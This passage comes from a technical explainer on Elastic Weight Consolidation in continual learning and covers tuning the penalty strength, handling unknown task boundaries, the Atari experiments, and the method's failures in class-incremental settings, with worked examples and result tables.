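Maltoni and Lomonaco point out that when a single penalty adds up each weight's importance across all earlier tasks, the total can only increase, so a large λ may eventually make training diverge. In the example above, suppose λ = 90 and each task adds 0.2 to the weight's importance. Training is stable with ten earlier tasks (a total of 2.0) but diverges with eleven (2.2). A λ that works on a short sequence can therefore fail on a longer one. The decay factor in online EWC reduces this risk.

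Their own solution is to divide the total by the number of tasks so far and cap the result. The highest λ they allow is then 1/(η × cap), which keeps the penalty from moving any weight past its anchor. They tested this on CORe50, which contains images of 50 objects, with ten classes in the first task and five in each of the next eight. The cap was 0.001, so with a learning rate of 0.001, for example, λ could be as high as a million. After three tasks, only about one weight in a thousand had reached the cap. They report that without changes of this kind, EWC and two similar methods either did not learn consistently across the tasks or forgot too much.

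Both changes depart from the derivation. The cap protects the most important weights less, relative to the rest. Dividing by the number of tasks keeps the old tasks' combined influence roughly constant, even though old classes outnumber new ones nine to one by the last CORe50 task.

### Tuning on old tasks requires old data

The usual way to choose λ is to test every candidate value on all the tasks, which requires the old examples that EWC was supposed to do without. It also uses information from future tasks, because the search restarts from the first task after seeing results on the last task. Van de Ven and Tolias object that this breaks the rule of visiting each task only once and in order.

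Choosing among five values of λ takes only about 2.3 bits of information from the old data, so the search may be tolerable when comparing methods under equal conditions. But it is impossible for someone who has no old data. In Farquhar and Gal's example, the second hospital could not test which λ preserves accuracy on the first hospital's patients.

Even with all the data available, tuning and testing on the same sequence can exaggerate how well a method works. *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (Cha and Cho, 2024) proposes tuning on one sequence and testing on another. In more than 8,000 class-incremental experiments using this procedure, most leading methods did not match their published performance. The same approach might allow λ to be chosen without private data, by tuning on a similar public sequence. The wide range of λ values in Wiest's experiments suggests that the public sequence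 would have to be very similar, and the network and importance calculation the same.

*Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (2024) describes a stricter set-up, in which the learner splits each task's data into training and validation sets and can use data from other tasks only if it is stored in a memory buffer. Without a buffer, only accuracy on the new task can guide the choice of λ. The λ that gives the highest new-task accuracy would usually be a small one, since the penalty restricts what the network can learn. There are exceptions, because a penalty can also reduce overfitting. When De Lange and colleagues trained on ten tasks from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, average validation accuracy on the task just learned was 50.2% with EWC and 48.5% without protection.

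### Starting strong and relaxing

De Lange and colleagues designed a procedure that uses only the new task's data but favours strong protection of earlier tasks. It works as follows for each new task.

1. Train copies of the old network on the new task without a penalty, using several learning rates. Record the best validation accuracy, A*, and the learning rate that produced it.
2. Go back to the old weights and train with EWC at that learning rate, starting with a high λ.
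3. If validation accuracy on the new task is at least (1 − p) × A*, accept the result. Otherwise, multiply λ by α and repeat step 2.
4. Keep the final λ as the starting value for the next task.

They set p = 0.2, so the network may lose up to a fifth of the accuracy it could have reached on the new task, and α = 0.5, so each failed attempt halves λ. Suppose A* is 50%, which makes the threshold 40%. If λ = 400 gives 31%, λ = 200 gives 37% and λ = 100 gives 42%, the procedure stops at 100.

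The halving procedure adjusts to the scale of the importance values. If a different calculation makes them all 128 times smaller, the procedure should stop seven halvings earlier, at a λ 128 times larger, provided λ starts high enough. De Lange and colleagues also note that a high initial λ compensates for importance values that have nearly vanished by the end of training. If λ is so high that training diverges, accuracy misses the threshold and the procedure lowers λ.

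In the task-incremental setting on Tiny ImageNet, EWC with this procedure averaged 42.4%, compared with 21.3% for unprotected training and 55.7% for joint training. The results depended heavily on network size.

| Network | Weights | EWC accuracy | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.6 million | 45.1% | 0.9 |
| Base | 3.5 million | 42.4% | 7.5 |
| Wide | 9.0 million | 31.1% | 17.1 |

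The wide network may have done poorly because the procedure can only lower λ. De Lange and colleagues started EWC at λ = 400. If that was already too weak for the wide network, it would have passed the accuracy test immediately, and the procedure would never have tried a stronger penalty.

### Whether this removes the need for old data

The steps need no old data, but the starting value of 400 came from earlier runs, which covered tasks that a real learner would not have seen yet. In those runs, De Lange and colleagues had noticed that λ consistently fell to a certain order of magnitude, so they started just above it to save time. A learner could start much higher instead, but going from 400,000 to about 400 takes ten halvings, each with another training run on the new task.

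A harder problem is that the procedure never measures forgetting. It lowers λ until the network learns the new task well enough, however much this harms performance on the old ones. Since λ never rises again, one difficult task can also weaken protection during all later tasks.

A search that stops at the first acceptable λ can also protect old tasks too much. In the worked example with two weights, λ = 10 gave a loss of 0.05 on task A and 0.50 on task B, while λ = 1 gave 0.16 and 0.02. If the user accepts any loss on B up to 0.50, a search that starts at λ = 10 stops there, with a combined loss of 0.55, about three times the 0.18 at λ = 1.

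The choice of learning rate has a similar weakness, since it is made in step 1, without regard to the old tasks. De Lange and colleagues repeated their training on a sequence of eight image collections with lower learning rates, like those that earlier studies had selected using validation data from all the tasks. There was then less forgetting with EWC and similar methods.

Users therefore choose p, the acceptable loss of accuracy on the new task, instead of choosing λ directly. This is better because p means the same thing in every network and users can decide on it in advance. But choosing p to achieve a particular accuracy on the old tasks would still require data from those tasks. Without those data, users can reasonably set p according to how much the new task matters, and start λ high enough that the first attempt fails the accuracy test.

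## Tasks without known boundaries

Measuring importance, storing the anchor and choosing λ all happen at the boundary between tasks. In most experiments, the researcher marks that boundary. A robot that drives from carpet onto gravel, or a program that forecasts network traffic, receives a continuous stream of data with no boundaries marked.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of outside help. A task identity names the current task and can guide the choice of behaviour. A task boundary signals that the task has changed and can tell the learner when to consolidate. EWC's penalty needs only the boundary, although many networks that use it also need the task's identity at test time.

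### What the boundary decides

EWC relies on task boundaries. It has to compute the importance values after the network has learned the old task and before new data change the weights. It computes them from all the data since the previous boundary, and it uses the last weights before the new task as the anchor to preserve. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* notes that the absence of boundaries is especially hard for Bayesian methods that, like EWC, summarise the past in a fixed set of parameters.

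The one-weight model used earlier for double counting shows what goes wrong when the boundary is misplaced. The loss on task A is ½w², the loss on task B is ½(w − 1)², and λ is 1. If consolidation happens at the right moment, training on B ends at w = 0.5, where each task has a loss of 0.125.

If EWC misses the switch from A to B and does not consolidate after A, no penalty restrains the weight, so it moves to 1 and the loss on A rises to 0.5. Consolidating later does not help, because the anchor is then 1 and A has already been forgotten. Even a short delay does damage. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight reaches 0.65 within ten steps. If EWC takes its anchor there, training on B ends at 0.83 and the loss on A is 0.34. A method that detects switches after they happen must therefore detect them quickly or keep a copy of slightly older weights.

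A false alarm during task A makes EWC consolidate a second time and count A's importance twice, so training on B leaves the weight at 0.33 instead of 0.5. After nine false alarms, the weight ends at 0.09, as if A had ten times as much data. A false alarm halfway through learning also limits how well EWC learns the current task. If the best weight is 1 and the false alarm comes when the weight is 0.5, the new penalty stops it at 0.75.

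The decay factor in online EWC limits the total importance, but every false alarm also shrinks the contribution of older tasks. At γ = 0.95, ten false alarms during one task remove 40% of that contribution.

Suppose the digits in a stream of images slowly rotate from upright to 90 degrees, and that the best value for a weight rises steadily from 0 to 1 as they turn. The loss has a curvature of 1 at every angle. Joint training on all angles would set the weight to 0.5. The table shows the weight's final value under online EWC if each consolidation adds an importance of 1 and training always reaches the minimum.

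| Consolidations before 90 degrees | Final weight |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One, at 45 degrees | 0.75 |
| Every 10 degrees | 0.56 |
| Every degree | 0.51 |

When the angle of the training images keeps changing, no single moment is right for consolidating, because the weights at any moment suit only the current angle. In a model that assumes exact importance values and complete training at every angle, the best policy is to consolidate all the time. But a real network sees only a few images before the angle changes again.

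### One stream, cut in three ways

When a stream has no natural boundaries, someone has to choose them. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) points out that automatic methods for finding boundaries still need a criterion from the experimenter, and that different criteria give different boundaries in the same stream. For example, the same behaviour could count as moving, running or extending a leg.

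In one experiment, a network learned to imitate a second network whose weights drifted smoothly. Dividing the same drift into more tasks, with the same total training, improved the first network's performance on parts of the data stream that resembled the final task and worsened it on parts that did not. The experiment used no protection against forgetting, so the choice of task boundaries affects forgetting itself as well as the methods meant to prevent it.

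Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026) included EWC in a similar test in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*. They used 40 weeks of traffic from a Czech internet provider and trained a network to predict the next ten minutes of traffic for 100 addresses. They divided the stream into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days and kept the network and training budget the same. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000, and forgetting, measured as the rise in error on earlier tasks from its lowest point.

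| Task length | Error, no protection | Error, EWC | Forgetting, no protection | Forgetting, EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 12.58 | 13.43 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| 30 days | 10.58 | 10.77 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| 44 days | 30.38 | 26.95 | 5.71 | −0.27 |

EWC looks slightly harmful with 9-day or 30-day tasks, but lowers the error by 11% with 44-day tasks. Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows, because task length also changes the test data and the scaling of the values to predict. Short tasks were also more sensitive to where the boundaries were placed. When Filat and colleagues moved each boundary by up to a day, the pattern of differences between tasks changed about twice as much for 9-day tasks as for 44-day ones.

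### Ten Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues faced the boundary problem in the original EWC paper when they trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn. The agent had to identify each game from the screen. It was a deep Q-network, which takes the four latest frames and estimates the future score for each of 18 joystick actions.

Each experiment used ten games drawn at random from 19 that a separately trained network could play at human level within 50 million frames. The agent trained on the games in random order, spending an extended period on each, and the same game could return several times. At regular intervals, the agent was tested on all ten games without training on them during the tests. The experiments covered ten sets of games, with four random seeds for each set.

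To recognise the current game, the agent used a hidden Markov model, which treats the game as a hidden state and infers it from what is visible. With each new frame, it updated the probability of every game c:

P(c now) ∝ P(frame | c) × Σ over c′ of P(switch from c′ to c) × P(c′ before)

The chance of a switch after t steps was 1/t, so after a million steps it was one in a million. The agent could still notice a new game, because a single frame can provide enough evidence to outweigh such a small chance. The model shrank each frame to 42 × 42 = 1,764 pixels and treated them as independent. If every pixel is 1% more probable under Pong than under Breakout, the whole frame is 1.01¹⁷⁶⁴, or about 42 million, times as probable. After a million steps, an agent that had been certain it was playing Breakout would then put the odds at 42 to 1 in favour of Pong.

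The agent learned to recognise new games in the same way. It kept one blank model in reserve. It trained every model on each short window of frames, but saved the changes only for the model that best explained the window. When that was the blank model, it became the model of a new game, and the agent created another blank one.

At each inferred switch, the agent computed the Fisher information from 100 batches of 32 experiences and took its current weights as the anchor. It applied the penalty only to games it had played for at least 20 million frames (five million decisions, at four frames per action). This threshold kept the agent from anchoring its weights to a game it had barely learned, and prevented a brief false detection of a new game from creating a penalty.

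Two further features helped the agent separate the games. It kept a buffer of past experience for each one and trained on batches from the current game's buffer. Each layer also had biases and gains specific to the game:

output of unit i = gainᵢ × (Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ × inputⱼ + biasᵢ)

The weights W were common to all games.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level, capped each score at 1 and added up the ten scores. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 and the agent never learned more than one game, whereas with EWC it learned several. The totals with and without EWC began to separate when the agent returned to games that EWC had already protected. Giving the agent the true game labels improved its scores only modestly, so recognising the games was not the main difficulty. The agent with EWC still scored below ten separately trained networks.

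### How much of the Atari result is due to EWC

The large gap between agents with and without EWC is good evidence that the penalty mattered, provided that the agents without it had the same buffers, biases and gains, which the paper does not state explicitly. The paper also reports no agent with the penalty but without these additions, so the experiment does not show that EWC alone would have been enough.

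The game-specific biases and gains also protect earlier learning, because training on one game cannot overwrite the values for another. They can reduce interference in the shared weights too. A gain near zero switches a unit off for one game, so different games can rely on partly different units. Henning and colleagues found that adding a few task-specific parameters and explicit task inference greatly improved EWC when the network was not told the task. They tested classifiers rather than game-playing agents, but their findings suggest that these additions account for a substantial part of the Atari result.

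The buffers also weaken the claim that the agent managed without old data, because when a game returned, its buffer could supply earlier experience for training. The paper's text gives the buffer size as 500,000 experiences, but its table of settings gives 50,000. Even at the smaller size, with one 84 × 84 greyscale frame per experience, a buffer takes about 350 MB, compared with about 52 MB for an anchor and one set of importance values for the network's roughly 6.5 million weights.

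Atari is also an unusually easy case for detecting task switches. The recogniser processed one frame at a time, which is enough to tell Pong from Breakout. It could not detect a change in the rules or the goal if the screen looked the same.

### Running averages and adaptive penalties

EWC++, the method from Chaudhry and colleagues, updates importance values with every batch, so it does not need a separate pass over the old data. But it still needs to know when each task ends, because it then stores the current importance values and weights and uses these fixed copies throughout the next task. Its good results come from experiments with known boundaries, such as task-incremental split CIFAR-100, where it reached 72.8%, compared with 44.4% without protection.

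A running average also discounts older data with each training step, rather than with each task. After n batches of a new task, earlier batches contribute (1 − α)ⁿ of the average. With α = 0.01, their share is 0.7% after 500 batches. A long task can thus erase the importance estimates from all earlier tasks, even if the boundaries are correct. *Affect and Effect* (2026), which applies such penalties to recognising emotions from brain signals, likewise combines a running importance estimate with an anchor from the end of the previous task.

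*STABLE* (Li, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) adapts the penalty's strength, λ, instead of the importance values. Accuracy on old tasks can drop sharply just after a switch, so a constant λ may be too weak at first and needlessly strong later. The method sets a limit on the distance between the current weights and the anchor, then raises λ when the distance is more than 5% above the limit and lowers it when the distance is more than 5% below.

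They tested the method on 100 tasks of two classes each from ImageNet-R, training small matrices added to a pretrained image network. Accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 0.7% without protection and 79.9% when training on all tasks together. They also report better results than with EWC, although their penalty treats all weights alike. However, the method needs known task boundaries, because it moves the anchor to the latest weights at each one. It also sets the distance limit using the first task, which assumes that later tasks need a similar amount of change.

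The term "task-agnostic" can be misleading. In *Relative Parameter Importance in Task-Agnostic Replay-Free Continual Learning*, Suresh, Nkisi-Orji and Wiratunga (2026) use it for networks that do not receive the task's identity at test time, but they still train these networks offline, one task after another.

### Consolidating on a plateau

In *Task-Free Continual Learning* (2018), Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars used the training loss to decide when to consolidate. A low, steady loss suggests that the network has learned the current data, so their method consolidates then, without waiting for a task switch.

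1. Track the mean and variance of the last five losses.
2. When both fall below set thresholds, update the importance values and take the current weights as the anchor.
3. Do not consolidate again until the mean loss rises above the last plateau's mean plus one standard deviation.
4. After such a peak, wait for the next plateau.

For example, if the losses on a plateau average 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a mean above 0.24 counts as a peak. Step 3 prevents a long plateau from triggering repeated consolidations. Because the method normally consolidates before the data change, it also avoids saving an anchor that the new task has already moved.

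The method measures importance with Memory Aware Synapses instead of the Fisher information. EWC's usual empirical Fisher would suit this rule poorly because it shrinks when the loss is low, which is when the rule consolidates. The method averages importance values over all consolidations instead of adding them up, so that they don't grow with every update.

The method also keeps a small buffer of the examples with the highest losses, at most 100 of them. It trains on these alongside new data and uses them to measure how important each weight is. This makes it partly a replay method, but the main comparisons still isolate the effect of the penalty because the networks trained without it had the same buffer.

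In one experiment, a network learned to tell actors apart while processing six episodes of *The Big Bang Theory* in order. An annotator indicated only whether two sequences of faces showed the same person. Without the penalty, accuracy rose by 20% at first but began to fall after the third episode. With the penalty, accuracy kept improving and ended as high as that of a network that saw the same data once in shuffled order. A network that went through the shuffled data several times did only 8% better.

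A simulated drone was also trained to avoid collisions in ten corridors, one after another. Its final accuracy over all corridors was about 80% with the penalty and 70% without it. The penalty even helped a real robot reduce collisions faster in one small arena, where the surroundings stayed the same but the data changed because the robot's own behaviour changed.

Aljundi and colleagues warn that if the thresholds are too low, the method never consolidates, and if they are too high, it consolidates so often that it preserves irrelevant knowledge and slows learning. They set the thresholds using the first episode of the series, which assumes that a small early sample is enough to determine what counts as a low loss for the rest of the stream.

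The rule also depends on new material raising the loss. If the digits rotated slowly, the network might adapt to each small change while its loss stayed low. The loss would then reach a first plateau but never peak, so the method would never consolidate again. It would go on protecting what the network learned about the first angles, but nothing learned afterwards. Lowering the peak threshold would catch slower changes but cause more false alarms.

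### Replacing the anchor with a learning rate

The rotation example suggested a simpler policy of consolidating all the time. In *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025) tested a version called EWC Stream, which treats every data point as a separate task. They trained a small network with 50 hidden units on 200 permutations of MNIST. EWC Stream and plain SGD both forgot severely, while online EWC, which was given the task boundaries, remained competitive.

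EWC's update rule suggests why. The penalty adds λFᵢ(θᵢ − anchorᵢ) to the gradient. If the anchor moves to the latest weights after every step, this term is zero at the start of each step, however important the weight is, and EWC becomes plain gradient descent. Consolidating every degree worked in the one-weight model only because training reached the minimum each time, so the weight moved away from its anchor and the penalty took effect.

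Applying the penalty exactly, by the weighted-average formula that removes the limit on step size, avoids this problem. With the anchor at the previous weights, the update becomes

new weight = old weight − η/(1 + ηλFᵢ) × gradient

In this version, the penalty becomes a lower learning rate for important weights. At η = 0.1, a weight with λFᵢ = 90 has a learning rate of 0.01, while one with zero importance stays at 0.1. The method needs no task boundary or stored anchor.

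However, a low learning rate only delays forgetting. In the one-weight model, at a rate of 0.01, the weight moves from 0 to 0.63 after 100 steps on task B and to 0.99 after 500. With the same λFᵢ of 90, a fixed anchor at 0 would stop it at about 0.01, however long training lasted. Retaining old learning indefinitely requires continually lowering the learning rate as data accumulate, which eventually prevents new learning.

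Bonnet and colleagues make this compromise explicit in their own method, MESU (Metaplasticity from Synaptic Uncertainty). It stores a mean μ and a variance σ² for each weight and treats every batch as a new task. The mean changes by

Δμ = −σ² × gradient + σ²/(Nσ₀²) × (μ₀ − μ)

where μ₀ and σ₀² are the mean and variance before any training. The variance acts as the learning rate, so weights the network is certain about change slowly. The second term gradually releases old knowledge by pulling the mean back towards μ₀. N is the memory window, the number of recent batches to remember.

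If H is the curvature of the loss for a weight, the weight's variance settles near 1/(NH + 1/σ₀²). With N = 10,000 and σ₀² = 0.01, a weight with curvature 1 has a learning rate of about 0.0001, while one with zero curvature keeps 0.01. A larger N preserves more earlier learning but limits new learning. An earlier method that corresponds to an infinite window could no longer learn new permutations properly, and its accuracy stayed at around 70%.

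Without being given task boundaries, MESU averaged 91.4% on the permutations within its memory window, compared with 88.5% for online EWC and 87.0% for Synaptic Intelligence, which were both given the boundaries. MESU requires more computation, because it has to sample the weights repeatedly during training and prediction.

A second experiment used CIFAR-10 followed by ten groups of classes from CIFAR-100. Bonnet and colleagues divided each task's data into as many as 16 parts and cycled through the tasks, training on one part of each at a time. EWC and Synaptic Intelligence got much worse as the number of parts grew, while MESU's accuracy remained high. Bonnet and colleagues attribute the decline to boundaries that no longer marked the end of a meaningful task. But the network had a separate output layer for each task, so even MESU relied on task labels. The data also changed abruptly in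 both experiments, so they don't show how well MESU would handle a slow rotation.

Users of MESU must also choose N before they know how long the stream's tasks will be. If a task is absent for much longer than N batches, the network will gradually forget it, even if it is important. The derivation assumes that each batch contributes equally to what the network has learned, which Bonnet and colleagues acknowledge may not hold when tasks differ in size or difficulty.

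*Unipolar Neuron Networks Trained by Recirculation for Reward-Based Continual Learning* (2026) also lowers learning rates instead of using an anchor, but it bases importance on how much each weight has recently changed. A weight that has changed little keeps its full learning rate, so an important weight that started near the right value could be left unprotected. When a weight stops changing, its importance decays and its learning rate slowly recovers, so protection for an unused task also fades. The update rule uses no task boundaries, but the network still depends on a code that identifies the current task and assigns it partly separate neurons and branches.

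## What a penalty on weights cannot do

EWC keeps important weights close to their old values. Better importance values, a well-chosen λ and accurate task boundaries help it do this, but some problems need more than that. The clearest example is telling apart classes from different tasks.

### Classes that never appear together

Van de Ven and colleagues ran EWC in all three test settings and compared it with replay from a store of up to 100 examples per class.

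| Benchmark and setting | No protection | EWC | Replay | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, task-incremental | 84.3% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Split MNIST, domain-incremental | 60.1% | 63.0% | 93.8% | 98.6% |
| Split MNIST, class-incremental | 19.9% | 20.6% | 88.8% | 98.2% |
| Split CIFAR-100, task-incremental | 61.4% | 76.3% | 76.4% | 78.8% |
| Split CIFAR-100, domain-incremental | 18.4% | 21.7% | 39.0% | 46.9% |
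| Split CIFAR-100, class-incremental | 7.7% | 8.2% | 37.6% | 49.8% |

When the network is given the task at test time, EWC is as accurate as replay. In the class-incremental setting, where the network is not given the task, EWC closes only about 1% of the gap between no protection and joint training on both split MNIST and split CIFAR-100. Replay closes 88% of the gap on split MNIST and 71% on split CIFAR-100.

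The usual explanation is that EWC gives the network no way to compare old classes with new ones. A network that has learned to tell 2 from 3, and can still tell 0 from 1, may be unable to tell 1 from 2, because no training batch contained both. Van de Ven and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and Maltoni and Lomonaco describe the same difficulty.

However, exact Bayesian updating would match joint training even if the two classes never appeared in the same batch. Van de Ven and colleagues kept all ten outputs active from the start, so the loss on an image of a 1 depends on how much probability the network gives to "2". The exact posterior after the first task includes that loss for every setting of the weights. A penalty based on this posterior would rise steeply as soon as the network began to mistake 1s for 2s. EWC loses this information when it replaces the posterior with a quadratic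 approximation around the anchor.

Suppose an old image of a 1 has a logit of 7 for "1" and 0 for "2", and ignore the other digits. The network gives "2" a probability of about 0.0009, so the importance of that output's bias (a constant added to its logit) is also only about 0.0009. Raising the bias is an easy way to classify 2s correctly in the second task, which contains no 1s. If the bias rises by 10, the network classifies the old image as a 2. The loss on that image rises from almost zero to 3.05, while EWC's penalty for the change is 0.05 at λ = 1.

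The full Fisher matrix would give the same penalty, because only one weight has moved. The error here therefore comes from the quadratic approximation around an anchor where the network's predictions are confident, rather than from the diagonal approximation. In a real network, leaving out the interactions between weights adds to the error.

Two of the study's results fit this account. Van de Ven and colleagues found little difference between keeping all ten outputs active and adding outputs only as new classes arrive. Keeping them all active should help in principle, because otherwise the old loss contains nothing about the new outputs, so the result suggests that EWC loses this information anyway. In the domain-incremental setting, EWC closed only 8% of the gap on split MNIST. The usual explanation cannot account for this, because all tasks share the same two output classes and the network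 never has to choose between one task's classes and another's.

A network can also compare classes only at test time. In the same study, a classifier with a separate generative model for each class picked the class whose model best fitted the image. It reached 93.8% accuracy on split MNIST and 46.8% on split CIFAR-100 in the class-incremental setting. It stored no old images, but the methods with generative models used up to three times as many parameters as the others.

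### Benchmarks that hide the failure

Early tests of EWC and similar methods rarely exposed this weakness. Farquhar and Gal point out that most papers ran split MNIST with a separate output layer for each pair of digits, and that some also trained only the current pair's layer. In such a test, when the network is shown an image of a 1, its score for "1" only has to be higher than its score for "0". The network could give "2" a far higher score and still be counted as correct.

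Farquhar and Gal therefore used a version with a single output layer. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) describes this version as always requiring a choice among all ten digits. Using one output layer instead of separate ones makes a large difference on other images too. When Maltoni and Lomonaco trained networks on six tasks from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, average accuracy was more than 30 points lower with one output layer for every method they tested both ways, including EWC.

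Permuted MNIST hides the problem in a different way, because the network starts a new permuted task with few confident wrong predictions to correct. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) measures the entropy of a network's predictions on the second task, where zero means complete certainty. The entropy was 0.45 on permuted MNIST and 0.003 on split MNIST.

Some recent papers still test EWC only in settings where it works. *Fishers for Free?* uses task-incremental benchmarks because EWC does poorly in the other two settings. That is reasonable for comparing importance estimates, but the resulting 76% on split CIFAR-100 does not show how well EWC would do if the network had to choose among all 100 classes.

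### How far better importance values help

The results of EWC-DR show that a weight penalty can avoid EWC's failure in class-incremental learning. EWC-DR reverses the logits when measuring importance. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* tests it on three image collections without storing old examples. The table gives accuracy over all classes at the end of training, with each collection divided into equal tasks. ImageNet-Subset has 100 classes of larger photographs.

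| Dataset | Method | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | EWC | 17.8% | 10.6% | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | EWC-DR | 46.9% | 29.4% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet-Subset | EWC | 20.8% | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| ImageNet-Subset | EWC-DR | 54.8% | 35.0% | 17.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | EWC | 20.2% | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | EWC-DR | 28.7% | 21.5% | 12.1% |

A network that perfectly recognised the latest task's classes and no others would score 20%, 10% and 5%. EWC's scores are close to these. EWC-DR scores 46.9% on CIFAR-100, more than twice what any single task could contribute, so the network must be distinguishing many classes that never appeared together in training.

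EWC-DR still loses most of its accuracy as the sequence gets longer. When the same 100 classes arrive in twenty groups instead of five, accuracy falls from 46.9% to 18.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 54.8% to 17.2% on ImageNet-Subset.

EWC-DR's largest gain over EWC in the paper, 53 points, comes from an easier arrangement of ImageNet-Subset, with 50 classes in the first task and the rest split across ten small tasks. EWC-DR ends at 58.9% and EWC at 5.8%. A method that only preserved the first task could score up to 50% here, so the equal splits are a better test of whether a method can keep adding classes.

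The same paper also trains a pretrained image-and-text model on four tasks in turn. In VQAv2, the model answers questions about pictures. In NLVR2, it checks statements against pairs of photographs, and in SNLI-VE, it judges whether an image supports a sentence. The last task, VCR, has multiple-choice questions that require common sense. Forgetting here is the share of a task's accuracy gain that later training removes.

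| Task | Final accuracy, EWC | Final accuracy, EWC-DR | Forgetting, EWC | Forgetting, EWC-DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 18.7% | 33.6% | 72.5% | 50.4% |
| NLVR2 | 52.1% | 66.5% | 90.7% | 27.5% |
| SNLI-VE | 41.8% | 50.9% | 79.4% | 57.5% |

On NLVR2, both methods first raised accuracy from about 50% to about 73%. EWC then lost nearly all of that gain, and EWC-DR lost about a quarter of it. EWC-DR did worse on the other two tasks, where it lost more than half of the gain. Both methods reached almost the same accuracy on each new task, so EWC-DR did not retain more by learning less.

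### Running out of room

Over a long sequence of tasks, a penalty can also leave the network too little freedom to learn new ones. The importance assigned to weights accumulates with each task, and the diagonal approximation causes the penalty to restrict changes in weight directions that do not matter to the old tasks.

Suppose a linear model has 100 weights and each task depends on one sum of all the weights, each with a plus or minus sign. Suppose also that the signs are such that each task's sum can change without changing the others. The model could then learn every task perfectly, and a penalty with the full Fisher matrix would allow this. But the diagonal gives every weight an importance of 1 for each task, so λ must be 100 to protect an old task's sum as strongly as the full matrix does. Then, after n earlier tasks, a new task's sum moves only 1/(n + 1) of the way to its target. That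 is a half for the second task, a quarter for the fourth and an eighth for the eighth.

In *Regularization-based Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Discrete Manufacturing*, Maschler, Pham and Weyrich (2021) saw something similar in data from a metal-forming press. The network had to recognise abnormal behaviour in the press's pumps, and each task was the production of a different item. They trained on 20 random sequences of five tasks and 20 of eight.

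| Method | Mean accuracy after five tasks | Mean accuracy after eight tasks | Worst task after eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66% | 61% | 50% |
| EWC, separate penalties | 77% | 73% | 64% |
| Online EWC | 82% | 75% | 68% |

Online EWC had the best averages, but in the longer sequences its accuracy on the task it was learning fell from 90% for the first task to 68% for the eighth. Maschler and colleagues conclude that their implementation had used up its capacity. With separate penalties, accuracy on the current task stayed between 85% and 91%, but the network forgot more.

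The settings may have made online EWC's decline much steeper than necessary. The study lists a γ of 10 for EWC. If this is the usual decay factor, which should lie between 0 and 1, the running importance of old tasks grew tenfold at each consolidation. By the eighth task, the first would have been weighted a million times as heavily as the seventh. Maschler and colleagues recommend tuning the settings for different sequence lengths.

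Other evidence suggests that accumulation is only part of the problem. In the Atari tests by Schwarz and colleagues, EWC restricted new learning as much after one earlier game as after five. A bigger network also does not reliably provide more room. In the Tiny ImageNet tests by De Lange and colleagues, EWC did worse in the wide network than in the small one.

### Good solutions far from the anchor

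As the confident two-label network showed, the penalty can be almost zero for weights far from the anchor that damage earlier learning. It can also rule out a distant solution that would be harmless.

Suppose the loss on task A is (w² − 1)²/8, which is zero at both w = 1 and w = −1. Training on A ends at w = 1, where the curvature is 1. The loss on task B is ½(w + 1)², so w = −1 gives zero loss on both tasks, and gradient descent on the sum of the two losses reaches it from w = 1. With λ = 1, EWC stops halfway, at w = 0, with a loss of 0.125 on A and 0.5 on B. At w = −1, the penalty, which approximates the increase in A's loss, is 2, but the true increase is zero.

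Real networks always have distant solutions of this kind. If two hidden units swap places, along with all their connections, the network computes the same function, but many of its weights may be far from their old values. EWC still penalises the distance. This does no harm if task B also has a good solution near the anchor. However, improving the importance estimate at the anchor would not identify which distant solutions are safe.

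Wiest acknowledges this limit for both EWC and his own IEWC. Each stores one set of importance values, measured at the old weights, and cannot update them as the network's sensitivity changes. He adds that a single average can hide sensitivity that appears only on some inputs. For example, one weight might have a gradient of 1 on one old image in a thousand and zero on the rest, while another has a gradient of 0.03 on every image. Both have an importance of about 0.001. Moving either weight by 3 adds about the same penalty, but the first change can shift the loss on the rare images by about 3, while the second shifts the loss on every image by only about 0.1. The penalty therefore gives little protection to an ability that few of the old examples depend on.

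Wiest suggests refreshing the importance values during later training or storing several sets for different kinds of input. Refreshing them may require old inputs, and several sets would take more storage.

### Skills already lost

EWC can slow forgetting, but it cannot make the network relearn a task. If the network already performed poorly on a task when EWC stored the anchor weights, the penalty preserves that poor performance. The same happens when training on the old task stops too early.

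This matters most in online EWC, which replaces the anchor after every task. In the one-weight model, where the loss is lowest at 0 for task A and at 1 for task B, training on B ends at 0.5. If a third task does not depend on this weight, online EWC leaves it at 0.5, and the lost accuracy on A does not return. Separate penalties are a partial exception because they keep A's original anchor. They would pull the weight back to 0.25, which lowers the loss on A from 0.125 to 0.03 but raises the loss on B from 0.125 to 0.28.

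In the manufacturing study, accuracy on a product dropped when training moved to the next one, and under online EWC it then stayed roughly level instead of recovering. Replay can recover lost accuracy because old examples provide a gradient towards the correct answers. In the Tiny ImageNet tests of De Lange and colleagues, accuracy on about half of the tasks rose during later training with iCaRL, a method that stores selected examples of each class. Average forgetting was −1.1 points for iCaRL, a net gain, and 7.5 for EWC. Part of iCaRL's improvement was due to low initial accuracy, since it classifies images by their distance to class averages and was less accurate than other methods on new tasks.

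### What a learner that never forgets would need

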